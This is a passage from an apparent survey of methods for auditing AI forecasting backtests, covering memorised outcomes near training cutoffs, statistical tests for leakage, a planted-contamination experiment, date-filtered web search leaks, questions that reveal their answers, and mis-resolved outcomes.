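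Zhang and Stadie attribute the pattern to *recency*, meaning that a model has more legitimate knowledge about events near its training cutoff than about events further away. Training data that end in September 2024 contain much more of the background to an election that November than to one in 2026. A model trained on them should therefore forecast the first election better, even though the data include neither result.

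A second result suggests that recency may not be the whole explanation. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to the same questions, from March to July 2026, none of the gaps was significant, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. They conclude that the size of the gap depends on the length of the period the questions cover. But if recency were the main cause, MiniMax-M3, with a cutoff in January 2026, should have had a clearly larger gap than GPT-5, with a cutoff in September 2024. MiniMax-M3 did have the largest gap (0.017) and GPT-5 the smallest (0.001), but the intervals are far too wide to tell them apart. The questions themselves may also have changed between 2024 and 2026, in which case the alarm would still be false.

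The check can also miss leakage. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, half of which had resolved by the end of 2024 and half after 29 June 2025. Four Claude models did slightly better after the supposed cutoff, with Brier scores of 0.196 to 0.220 on the earlier questions and 0.183 to 0.192 on the later ones. They found no sharp sign of memorisation.

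However, two older Qwen models improved by similar amounts, 0.021 and 0.030. The paper gives their cutoff as October 2023 and places both sets of questions after it, so the later questions were probably easier, which can hide leakage in the earlier ones. The dividing date was also wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has a cutoff of January 2026. About 40% of the questions counted as unseen had resolved before then.

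### Why more questions don't help

Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 on questions resolved before its training cutoff and 0.20 on questions resolved after it. This gap could occur without leakage if the training data contained more background information about the earlier period. Alternatively, the model's score without leakage could be 0.20 in both periods, with memorized outcomes improving the earlier score by 0.05. Both explanations fit the same forecasts and outcomes.

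Zhang and Stadie prove that this problem is general. Write m for the measured Brier score before the cutoff, m₀ for the honest score on the same questions and L for the inflation:

m = m₀ − L

The evaluator observes only m. After the cutoff, L is zero, so the measured score equals the honest score. But the post-cutoff score does not determine m₀ before the cutoff, because recency and question difficulty can move the honest score in either direction. Every value of m₀ from m to 1 is consistent with the data, so the inflation can be anything from 0 to 1 − m, which is 0.85 in the example. More questions make the estimate of m more precise but do not narrow this range.

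The upper end is unrealistic, since an honest score of 1 would mean being certain and wrong every time. An evaluator might reasonably assume that the honest model would do at least as well as someone who always says 50%, which would score 0.25. The range then shrinks to between 0 and 0.10, which still covers everything from a clean backtest to one that mostly reflects memory.

### What partial recall is worth

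A model need not remember an outcome clearly to profit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The remaining error is then (1 − w) times the honest error. Since the Brier score is the squared error, it falls from the honest value b₀ to (1 − w)²b₀. The inflation on that question is the difference:

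b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w)

b₀ is 0.49 for an event that happened and that the model would have given a 30% chance without leakage. The table shows how the score changes with the amount of recall.

| Share recalled (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.40 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.24 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.12 | 75% |
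| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Half recall yields 75% of the full gain because halving an error cuts its square by three quarters. With the log score, the same move from 30% to 65% yields about 64% of the gain from moving to 100%. For measures such as the share of programming problems solved, Zhang and Stadie show that the gain is proportional to w.

Because of the other factor, b₀, leakage inflates the score most where the honest forecast would have been badly wrong. Suppose a model fully remembers ten outcomes in a backtest of 100 questions. If the ten were surprises with an honest Brier score of 0.49 each, the average improves by 0.049. It improves by only 0.001 if the model would have assigned each right answer a probability of 90% anyway. Knowing only that 10% of the questions were contaminated therefore gives a reader little idea of how far to trust the score.

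The formula leaves out misleading memories, such as a vague recollection of a deal that in fact fell through. These would make w negative.

### A jump at the cutoff

To get around the proof, the evaluator needs information from outside the backtest, such as the model's training cutoff date. The model's memory of outcomes should stop at that date, while its legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. If accuracy without leakage would change smoothly across the cutoff, any sudden drop in accuracy there measures the leakage just before it. Economists call this design a *regression discontinuity*.

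Li and colleagues, who told nine models to ignore everything after January 2023, found large jumps of this kind. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its training cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's worsened by about 0.17 at its cutoff around the end of 2024. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, between the two cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was if anything slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21).

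Question difficulty cannot explain that pattern, because both models answered the same questions. However, part of DeepSeek's advantage may come from background news from autumn 2024. That news also counts as leakage when the as-of date is in January 2023, but some of it would be legitimate if the as-of date were in November 2024.

The method has several weaknesses:

- It measures leakage only at the boundary, where there may be little of it, since the web has had less time to write about the most recent outcomes.
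- Some outcomes are practically settled before they are official. If a model read in November that a lawsuit was all but lost, it will also do well on the verdict in January, and the jump shrinks.
- Anything else that changes at the cutoff, such as the mix of questions, can create or hide a jump.

Estimating the inflation over the whole period before the cutoff requires extending the leakage-free trend backwards from the questions after it. Zhang and Stadie tried this with programming problems. The correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the curve they fitted and how much post-cutoff data they used, so they did not report one.

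### A comparison with a clean model

The second option is to compare the model with another one that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. The clean model shows how much scores would have changed between the two periods without leakage. With Brier scores, the estimate is

inflation = (model's score after − before) − (clean model's score after − before)

This is a *difference-in-differences*, and the Polymarket figures allow a rough example. Claude Opus 4.1, whose March 2025 cutoff falls between the two sets of questions, went from 0.211 to 0.183. The larger Qwen model went from 0.231 to 0.210. The estimate is −0.028 − (−0.021) = −0.007, which shows no sign of inflation, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate its standard error.

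The two models can differ in accuracy, because a constant difference cancels, but without leakage their scores must change by the same amount from one period to the next. If the clean model is weak, it may have so little information about either period that its accuracy hardly falls over time. The comparison then counts the stronger model's normal decline in accuracy as leakage. If the clean model's accuracy falls faster than the other model's would without leakage, the comparison underestimates leakage.

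Evaluators can partly test this assumption on questions that resolved after both cutoffs, where the gap between the two models should stay constant. Zhang and Stadie ran this test on Qwen3.5 and its clean counterpart, GPT-5. They had chosen GPT-5 because the two models had similar accuracy profiles, but the gap still drifted by 0.015 a month. The average dates of the two periods they compared were nine and a half months apart, so if the drift had been the same throughout, it would have added about 0.14 to an estimate of only 0.020. Leakage would obscure any drift in the earlier period, so nobody knows whether the rate was the same then.

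### Planting leakage in a model

To check their estimators against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie created the leakage themselves. They continued training two copies of the downloadable model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on the same 95 million tokens of text. They mixed in news-style articles about ForecastBench questions that had resolved before an artificial cutoff of April 2026. One copy was trained on articles that stated the outcomes, and the other on the same articles with the outcomes removed, so that it gained the background knowledge without the answers.

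The experiment used 988 questions that the original model did not already answer correctly with confidence. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 articles. With no articles, the two copies had almost the same Brier score (a difference of −0.003). The copy that had read the outcomes scored better by about 0.01 after 1 article, about 0.04 after 16 and 0.063 after 64.

The gain came mostly from hard questions, as the formula predicts. With 64 articles, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions fell within the confidence intervals for seven of ten groups of questions. Its largest error was on the hardest group, where the model recalled less than average and the formula overestimated the inflation.

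The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the copy with leakage and 0.012 for the clean one, so the method distinguished them. The simple before-and-after check would have too, with gaps of 0.053 and 0.001. But the 0.052 jump was about twice the true inflation, which averaged 0.024 per question.

Much of the excess came from a general lean towards No, which the model learned because 83% of the planted outcomes were No. Its probabilities for Yes were about ten percentage points lower than the clean copy's, even on questions that no article had mentioned. Before the artificial cutoff, the lean barely affected the score because few questions resolved Yes. After the cutoff, about 36% did, and the lean worsened the Brier score by 0.028. An evaluator who sees only a jump at the cutoff can't tell whether the model had become better before it or worse after it.

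The same lean towards No may explain a discrepancy in the dose results. Zhang and Stadie estimated w from how far the forecasts had moved towards the outcomes. Their estimate rose only from 0.24 with one article to 0.42 with 64. By the formula, inflation should then have grown by a factor of about 1.6, but the measured inflation rose roughly sixfold. Because most outcomes were No, a general lean in that direction would look like recall even where the model had learned little about the particular question.

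A short burst of extra training on one model may not represent how commercial models learn about news, so Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed results from Hubble, a set of models whose developers had included test questions and their answers in the training data from the start. Including sixteen copies of a question raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The questions came from ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests, so this result confirms that repetition inflates scores but doesn't show how much it would inflate forecasting scores.

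### Results for deployed models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps at the cutoffs of four commercial or downloadable models. They compared the 90 days before each cutoff with the 90 days after it, and used MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 to account for changes in the questions. Positive estimates suggest leakage.

| Model | Cutoff | Estimated jump | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
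| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | 0.053 |

None of these jumps is significant. But the planted experiment produced a jump of 0.052, which is below the minimum detectable effect for all four models, so a model with that much leakage could easily have shown no significant jump.

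Zhang and Stadie also compared GPT-5 with five other models, including Qwen3.5, on questions from before and after July 2025. The simple gaps between the two periods were all positive, up to 0.060. After the comparison with GPT-5, the estimates ranged from −0.034 to +0.020, and none was significantly positive. When they deliberately replaced GPT-5 with the much older and weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, as expected with a poorly matched comparison model.

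This test can miss leakage. Qwen3.5's developers give its cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have seen outcomes from both before and after July 2025. If memory improved both sets of scores equally, the estimated inflation would be zero.

The only significant result on forecasting questions is for GPT-5.5. Zhang and Stadie compared its backtested forecasts with live forecasts from two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. The live forecasts came from ForecastBench's archive and cannot contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124.

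This is decent evidence that GPT-5.5 remembered some outcomes, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Only 60 of the 399 questions resolved before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie clustered questions by source and month, so four sources and three months give at most 12 clusters before the cutoff, too few for a reliable interval. The same method also gave a significant jump of 0.030 on 1 April 2026, when GPT-5.5 had no cutoff, and other false jumps reached 0.048. Widening the window to 120 days lowered the estimate to 0.061. If GPT-5.5 also picked up a general lean, as the planted model did, the average inflation per question could be much smaller than the jump.

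The table's estimate for GPT-5.5 at the same date is only 0.034. One reason may be that the two models it is compared with have cutoffs in January 2026, so they could have memorised the same outcomes. Subtracting their inflation would then hide some of GPT-5.5's inflation.

The method also worked on programming problems from contests with known dates, where earlier research had documented contamination. GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9 percentage points at its own cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5, with no significant drops at the other dates tested. But when Zhang and Stadie extended the test to newer models, the estimate for GPT-5 was significantly negative (−0.119), because the comparison models improved more on the later problems. The same kind of mismatch could also produce a significant positive estimate.

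The main limitation of these audits, for claims about matching the best human forecasters, is precision. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports Brier scores on market questions in the spring of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, a gap of 0.02 a few months before the Forecasting Research Institute announced parity. Those forecasts were live, but a backtest used to show that a model matches superforecasters would have to rule out inflation of about that size. The smallest effects these audits could reliably detect ranged from about 0.053 to 0.111. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about seven times as many independent questions for the audit at 0.053, and about 31 times as many for the one at 0.111.

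### Forecasting whether cancer trials finish

Fezzi's November 2026 audit of cancer-trial forecasts shows what can go wrong when researchers choose the wrong date or comparison. In the main test, four models estimated the probability that each of 675 trials would be completed, based on its design. All the trials had started after 2015, and 166 had stopped early.

Fezzi mainly used the *AUC*, which measures how well the forecasts ranked the trials. It is the probability that a randomly chosen completed trial received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen stopped one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't measure whether the probabilities themselves are sensible. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an AUC of 0.767, but it answered exactly 0% or 100% for most trials, and its Brier score was worse than that of a constant forecast.

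Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.923, and a conventional statistical model trained on older trials reached 0.716. Part of each score came from leaked information in the input. The registry lists how many patients a trial actually enrolled, which for a stopped trial is the number enrolled when it stopped. Fezzi compared old versions of the records and found that the ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone had an AUC of 0.755. Planned enrolment, the only enrolment figure a forecaster could have known at the start, had no predictive value. Without the enrolment figure, the statistical model fell to 0.556, while Claude still reached 0.899.

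A researcher might test whether memory explained the rest by using a *temporal holdout*, a set of later cases kept apart for testing. Fezzi first divided the trials by when their results appeared in the registry. From the oldest group to the newest, Claude's AUC without enrolment fell only from 0.915 to 0.886, while the statistical model's AUC with enrolment fell from 0.789 to 0.550. Since a statistical model trained on older trials can't have memorised the outcomes of newer ones, this looks like good evidence that the newer trials were harder and that Claude was not relying on memory.

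A nearly flat AUC across the groups doesn't rule out leakage, because a model that remembers all the groups about equally well will also have one. None of the groups was really unseen. Every trial had finished collecting data on its main outcome before Claude's cutoff, even if its results appeared later. From the design alone, Claude could give the exact registry number for 66% of the trials in the newest group.

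The statistical model declined for a different reason. In the oldest group, stopped trials had enrolled a median of 63 patients, compared with 311 for completed ones. The stopped trials in the newest group had run for longer and enrolled a median of 358, so enrolment no longer revealed the outcome. The model's score therefore reflected how much the input leaked, rather than the difficulty it appeared to control for.

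Another test suggested more directly that the models were relying on memory. Fezzi gave them only a trial's title and registry number and invited them to use what they remembered. Each model's AUC was within 0.016 of its AUC when given the full trial design without enrolment.

On the 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff, Claude's AUC was 0.722 and GPT-5.5's was 0.647. Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek scored below 0.6, and neither was significantly better than chance. The drop from the main test is another before-and-after gap, which combines the effects of lost memory, less recent knowledge and a different set of trials. The statistical model without enrolment scored about the same on both sets (0.556 and 0.566). Using it as the clean model would attribute Claude's whole drop to memory, even though a score this close to chance could barely fall if the later trials were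 harder to predict.

Fezzi instead compared models with different cutoffs. Of the 136 trials, 93 became final between GPT-5.5's cutoff and the end of June 2026, so only Claude could have seen their outcomes. The other 43 became final after both cutoffs. If memory explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, the lead should have been larger on the 93 trials. But it was significantly smaller there, at 0.010 compared with 0.237 on the other 43. Two similar comparisons with Gemini showed the same pattern, but the differences were not significant.

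Fezzi takes this as evidence that memory does not explain the differences between the models, but accepts that all of them remember many trials. The conclusion about differences depends heavily on a few cases, because all three comparisons use the same 43 trials, of which only nine had stopped. Moving one stopped trial from the bottom of a model's ranking to the top would change that model's AUC by 0.11.

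## Leakage through search results and through the questions

A model whose training data end before the as-of date can still find the outcome during a backtest, because most forecasting bots search the web. Developers usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before the as-of date. The search engine filters by the date it has on record for each page, but the bot reads the page's current text, which may include later edits.

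### Why date filters fail

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return relevant later information. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They ran the queries on Google with the date filter set to the day the question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and then did the same with DuckDuckGo. A language model, given the question and its answer, graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

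| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

The model's grades are approximate. On a sample of 134 pages, human reviewers gave the same grade 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

Later information got past the filters in four main ways:

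- Editors update old pages. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023.
- Sidebars show current news. A 2016 article on the same subject contained nothing new, but its list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- Some pages carry wrong dates. One page gave 2020 as its last update and stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
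- A missing event can also be a clue. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which all but answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

Live data cause similar problems. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system, describes a query to a search service about the shares of the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The reply included the price on 23 July 2025, taken from a live display on a finance website.

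Searches with older as-of dates leak more. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained information from after the as-of date, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. The 2025 pages have had less time to change, so the same backtest will probably leak more if someone repeats it in a few years.

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page revealing the answer. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose training cutoff predates the questions. The model's Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only the clean pages and 0.108 with only the pages graded 3 or 4. So on these questions, nearly all of the improvement from searching came from leakage.

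The inflation over a whole backtest would be smaller, because many questions have no page that reveals the answer. If 41% of questions gained 0.134 and the rest gained nothing, the average inflation would be about 0.055. That is more than twice the gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench. A real bot might gain less, since it would read the leaking pages alongside dozens of clean ones.

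### Today's ranking of yesterday's pages

A search engine can leak information even if every page it returns is old, because its ranking reflects what people find important today. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

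They also compared search results for two dates. Searching for "October 7" among pages from before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the Hamas attack on Israel took place in 2023. Searching for "June 18" returned mostly neutral results about the date, which did not mention the Battle of Waterloo.

These examples are suggestive, but they don't show how much ranking improves forecasts. Some of the association may be legitimate, since Congress already counted electoral votes on 6 January before 2021, and one of the "jan 6" results was misdated. But this kind of leak is hard to remove, because a filter that checks pages one at a time won't detect it.

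The remedy is to rank pages with a method that uses no later information, such as counting how often the search terms appear, or with an older language model. Both will probably find fewer useful pages than a modern search engine.

### From leaking results to affected questions

With more safeguards, the share of leaking results can be much lower. Ma and colleagues used date-limited search and then had a second model remove results with later information. Another model checked 10,000 of the remaining results and flagged 137 (1.37%) as leaks. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks among 1,000 of the results it had passed. Finding none in 1,000 is still compatible with leaks in about 0.3% of the passed results, which would raise the total to about 1.7%.

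Alur and colleagues report a similar figure, 1.65% of search results, but it is probably too low. A model flagged 236 of 4,411 search responses as possible leaks. In a manual check of 502 responses, about a fifth of the flags were correct, which implies about 47 real leaks among the 236. The model caught 16 of the 25 leaks in the check, or 64%. Dividing 47 by 0.64 gives an estimated total of about 73 leaks, or 1.65% of the 4,411 responses.

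However, flagged responses made up 16% of the manual check and only 5% of all responses, so the check overstated the share of leaks that the model flagged. Of the 421 unflagged responses in the check, 9 leaked. At that rate, the 4,175 unflagged responses would contain about 89 leaks, for a total of about 136, or 3.1% of all responses. This estimate is rough because it depends on only nine cases.

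Even a low rate per result can affect many questions, because a bot reads many results for each one. If each result leaks with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k results leaks is

1 − (1 − r)^k

| Share of results that leak | 8 results per question | 30 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37% | 10% | 34% | 75% |
| 3.1% | 22% | 61% | 96% |

Ma and colleagues allowed four searches with five results each, or up to 20 results. A filter like theirs removes more than half, which would leave fewer than ten, so the column for eight results is closest to their test. Thirty results would be a fairly small number for a bot that searches freely.

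In practice leaks are clustered, which lowers these figures. Several queries about one question may return the same edited page, and a famous outcome appears on many pages. The share of questions affected is the average number of leaks per question divided by the average number per affected question. If each question has 30 results and 1.37% of results leak, there are 0.41 leaks per question on average. If each affected question has three leaks, 14% of questions are affected, instead of the 34% expected if leaks were independent.

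The Google audit suggests how strongly pages that reveal answers can cluster on the same questions. In the 2025 sample, each question had an average of 2.6 such pages. If the other affected questions had the same average, only about 1.1% of all pages revealed an answer. These pages affected 41% of questions, but would have affected about 66% if they had been spread at random.

Ma and colleagues counted any later fact as a leak, even one that didn't help with the question, so some affected questions still have useful scores. But several leaking pages can confirm each other. In the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, adding pages with major clues to those that revealed the answer improved the Brier score from 0.129 to 0.108.

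The leak rate also depends on which model does the searching. When Alur and colleagues built their system on gpt-oss-120b, 17% of its queries leaked, and leaks affected 57% of the questions. This model scored better than any other they tried, a result they called "a mirage".

### What a filter removes

Ma and colleagues also tested how much their filter changes scores. Four models answered 300 questions with fixed answer options under three conditions. Scores run from 0 to 100, and random guessing would get about 34.

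| Model | No search | Date limit and filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45 | 56 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 58 | 73 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41 | 59 | 72 |

Removing the filter added 13 to 16 points, which is more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark. A weak model with a leaky search tool could therefore beat a strong model with a clean one.

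But leakage accounts for only part of the 13 to 16 points. The filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results. It was instructed to drop anything tied to a date after the cutoff, including schedules and predictions, and to drop a result when in doubt. A forecaster at the time could have read that a vote was due in May or that analysts expected a rate cut, so a bot that never sees such pages may score worse than it would have in a live test.

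The filter also made mistakes, such as removing a page from September 2025 because it judged the page to be later than a cutoff in April 2026. The cutoff itself caused a leak because it was only one day before a question's recorded resolution date. A question about the Monaco Grand Prix resolved on 8 June 2026, but a report on the race was already online on 7 June. One version of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and was right in all three attempts, while another didn't search and was wrong each time. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), another backtest, leaves a gap of two days before the recorded closing date, which would have excluded that report.

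Some filters are given the question and its outcome so that they can recognise pages that reveal the outcome, including the one in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Such a filter may also remove honest forecasts that turned out to be right. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) cites a case where the Agentic Time Machine filter withheld a forecast of award nominations published two days before they were announced. If seven of ten election previews favour the eventual winner and the filter removes four of those seven, the bot sees three previews on each side and the race looks even.

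Filtering can also make a bot look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues describe an article that pointed to the wrong outcome until someone updated it. The original version could have misled a forecaster at the time, but the bot never retrieves it because the filter removes the updated page. A low leak rate after filtering therefore doesn't guarantee an unbiased score.

Murphy limited searches by date, had a model screen the results, applied the same date limit to its data tools and blocked the web pages that settle the questions. The date limit on searches leaks, but it still leaves the screening model far fewer pages to read and discard.

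### Frozen archives

An archive of saved pages avoids most of these judgments. If a crawler saved a page before the as-of date, the saved copy can't contain anything later. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) uses 17.4 million news articles that a crawler collected between June 2024 and September 2025. The articles' own dates range from 1995 to 2029, so the paper relies on the collection date instead. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays such an archive one day at a time. The bot has no other source of news, and new articles appear in its folder only when it moves to the next day.

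The main drawback is that the bot can find only what someone saved. Wang and colleagues measured its effect with eight models and 287 questions, all with an as-of date of 1 July 2026. Their archive contains about 20 million news pages and old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles, and its ranking uses only text from before the as-of date. They also tried live web search with a reviewing model that was given neither the question nor the answer. The reviewing model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

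Compared with no search, the archive improved the Brier Index by an average of 2.7 points, screened web search by 3.5 and the two together by 3.4. Wang and colleagues take the small differences as a sign that the screening let little later information through. That is plausible, but screened search did slightly better than the archive for all eight models, and these scores can't show whether the extra points came from useful pages or from missed leaks.

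Adding web search helped most in technology, health and culture, where many questions are about whether a launch or approval will happen as planned. Company and regulator websites provide good evidence on such questions before the planned date and often contain the answer afterwards.

As a check, the same model reviewed 3,087 pages again with more reasoning and found later information in 14 that it had passed the first time. At that rate, about 0.5%, roughly one question in seven would be affected if each question had 30 independent pages.

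Archives can also leak through their search tools. Wang and colleagues criticise BTF-2, an earlier benchmark with an archive, because it ranks pages with today's Google search before removing those outside the archive. Another risk is choosing questions to suit the archive. They cite Hindcast, a backtest that kept only Polymarket questions where earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. This leaves out surprises, which are the hardest questions for any forecaster.

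The strictest option is to avoid the open web. Jajal and colleagues forecast company takeovers using only regulatory filings, company statements and other commercial data with reliable dates. This works well for takeovers, because these documents contain much of the evidence, but it would seriously limit forecasts about wars or elections.

### Questions with only one possible answer

Even with a perfect archive, the question itself can give away the outcome. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, which she would have done in 2026. She died in 2022, so a researcher building a backtest in 2025 could include the question. In 2025, the question could have been resolved only if the answer was No, so a forecaster who knew when the backtest was built could deduce the answer without knowing anything about her health.

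Paleka and colleagues call this *logical leakage*. It disappears once enough time has passed for either answer to be possible, so the same question would be fine in a backtest run in December 2026.

Logical leakage more often reveals that the answer is Yes. Suppose 100 questions ask about events that each have a 20% chance of happening within ten years. After two years, about four of the events have happened. A dataset of resolved questions will include only those four, so the answer to every question of this type in the dataset is Yes.

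One real example, from a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues, asks whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset gave away their answers in this way. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%. If a bot would otherwise have a Brier score of 0.15 on those questions, answering them all perfectly would improve its overall score by about 0.006 in the first dataset and 0.015 in the second. A developer who tunes a bot on such questions may teach it that distant deadlines mean Yes, even if the bot never works out the logic.

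The solution is to include a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed the answer by now, whatever it turned out to be. This usually means waiting until the question's deadline has passed, even if the event happened early.

### Questions written from news

Researchers can produce thousands of backtest questions by having a language model write them from news articles. But the news mostly reports things that happened, so the answers to these questions tend to be Yes. For example, an article might report that schools in Nevada have closed, while articles rarely report that schools in Washington are open as usual.

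Questions generated from news articles can also be suspiciously specific. One question in Daily Oracle, a dataset of this kind, is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand. A forecaster who took the question at face value would give it a tiny probability, but one who knew it came from a news article would say Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way, though they call this a subjective judgment.

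Generating questions from news can also leave out important ones. If a company shuts down early in 2025, journalists will write little about it later that year. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 (the correct answer is zero), but a model that writes questions from later news is unlikely to include that one.

To test for such patterns, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model, a version of DeBERTa from 2021, to answer the questions from their wording alone. It had no search tool and was too old to have been pretrained on text about the outcomes. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

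| Questions | Chance | Accuracy | Share of the gap between chance and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, yes or no | 50% | over 80% | over 60% |
| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | up to 80% | up to 73% |
| Four options, rewritten with a newer model and better prompts | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Manifold | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 55% | 10% |

The small model may score above chance because it has learned a legitimate base rate, such as that politicians rarely resign by a given date. This could explain the results for Metaculus and perhaps for Manifold, a site where users write their own questions. But it is hard to believe that a small model with no news could reach 80% accuracy on four-option questions through legitimate forecasting. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the questions are good, because a more capable model might find subtler patterns in them.

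One partial fix is to add altered versions of the questions that have the opposite answer. This balances the answers, but the questions can remain oddly specific. Another is to check whether the text of each question contains its answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions with short answers copied word for word from news articles. Wang and colleagues note that over 40% of the questions selected for this dataset contained the answer before editing.

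It is better to choose the events without knowing what happened. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write their 1,499 questions before the outcomes existed. About 29% resolved Yes, close to the usual share on Metaculus. Wang and colleagues tried to choose events blindly in a backtest. Their software uses calendars and news from before the as-of date to find events that were still pending then, and sets any thresholds by a fixed rule. For example, it asked whether UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first reported for the previous quarter. The method isn't yet fully blind, because the process that produced some of the first 287 questions had access to the outcomes.

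### Wrong resolutions

Automatically written questions also need answers, and checking them by hand is slow. An expert hired by Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes per question, so the team had three AI agents research each outcome and added a fourth when the three disagreed. The expert checked 100 of the results and found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been cancelled because the required data were unavailable. From this, the team estimates an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%).

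They also estimate that 3.9% of their questions should be cancelled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, so the automatic questions may be no worse than human-written ones in this respect. But the three main agents, all based on Gemini 3 Pro, would not have cancelled any of the automatic questions. These agents tended to rely on short search excerpts without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source.

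A few wrong resolutions can badly distort the log score. Suppose each event in a dataset has a 0.1% chance of happening, and the evaluator records the wrong outcome 2% of the time. About 2.1% of the recorded outcomes will then be Yes. A forecaster who correctly says 0.1% gets an average log score of −0.146, while one who says 2% gets −0.102. With correct resolutions, the first forecaster would have scored better, at −0.008 compared with −0.024.

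In general, if a share η of yes-or-no outcomes is recorded wrongly at random, the best forecast for an event with true probability p is no longer p but

η + (1 − 2η)p

This also applies to the Brier score, which penalizes honesty much less. In the example, the accurate forecaster's Brier score is only about 0.0004 worse than the other's.

Paleka and colleagues calculate how much a forecaster's log score could improve by keeping every forecast between t and 1 − t. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fraction η of outcomes is wrong, the best limit is t = 2η/(1 + 2η), and the gain per question is 2η − ln(1 + 2η). With 2% of outcomes wrong, the forecaster should stay between about 4% and 96%, but this improves the average score by less than 0.001. The gain is larger when many events are nearly certain, as in the example above.

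Wrong resolutions can also change who wins a comparison. If one bot says 0.1%, another says 3% and the evaluator wrongly records a Yes, the first bot loses 340 points for that question on Metaculus's head-to-head scale. Over 100 questions, this mistake alone lowers its average by 3.4 points. That is almost as large as the margin of error in Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison between bots and professionals, where the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, or about 3.6 points either side of its middle.

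## Copying the crowd and beating the market

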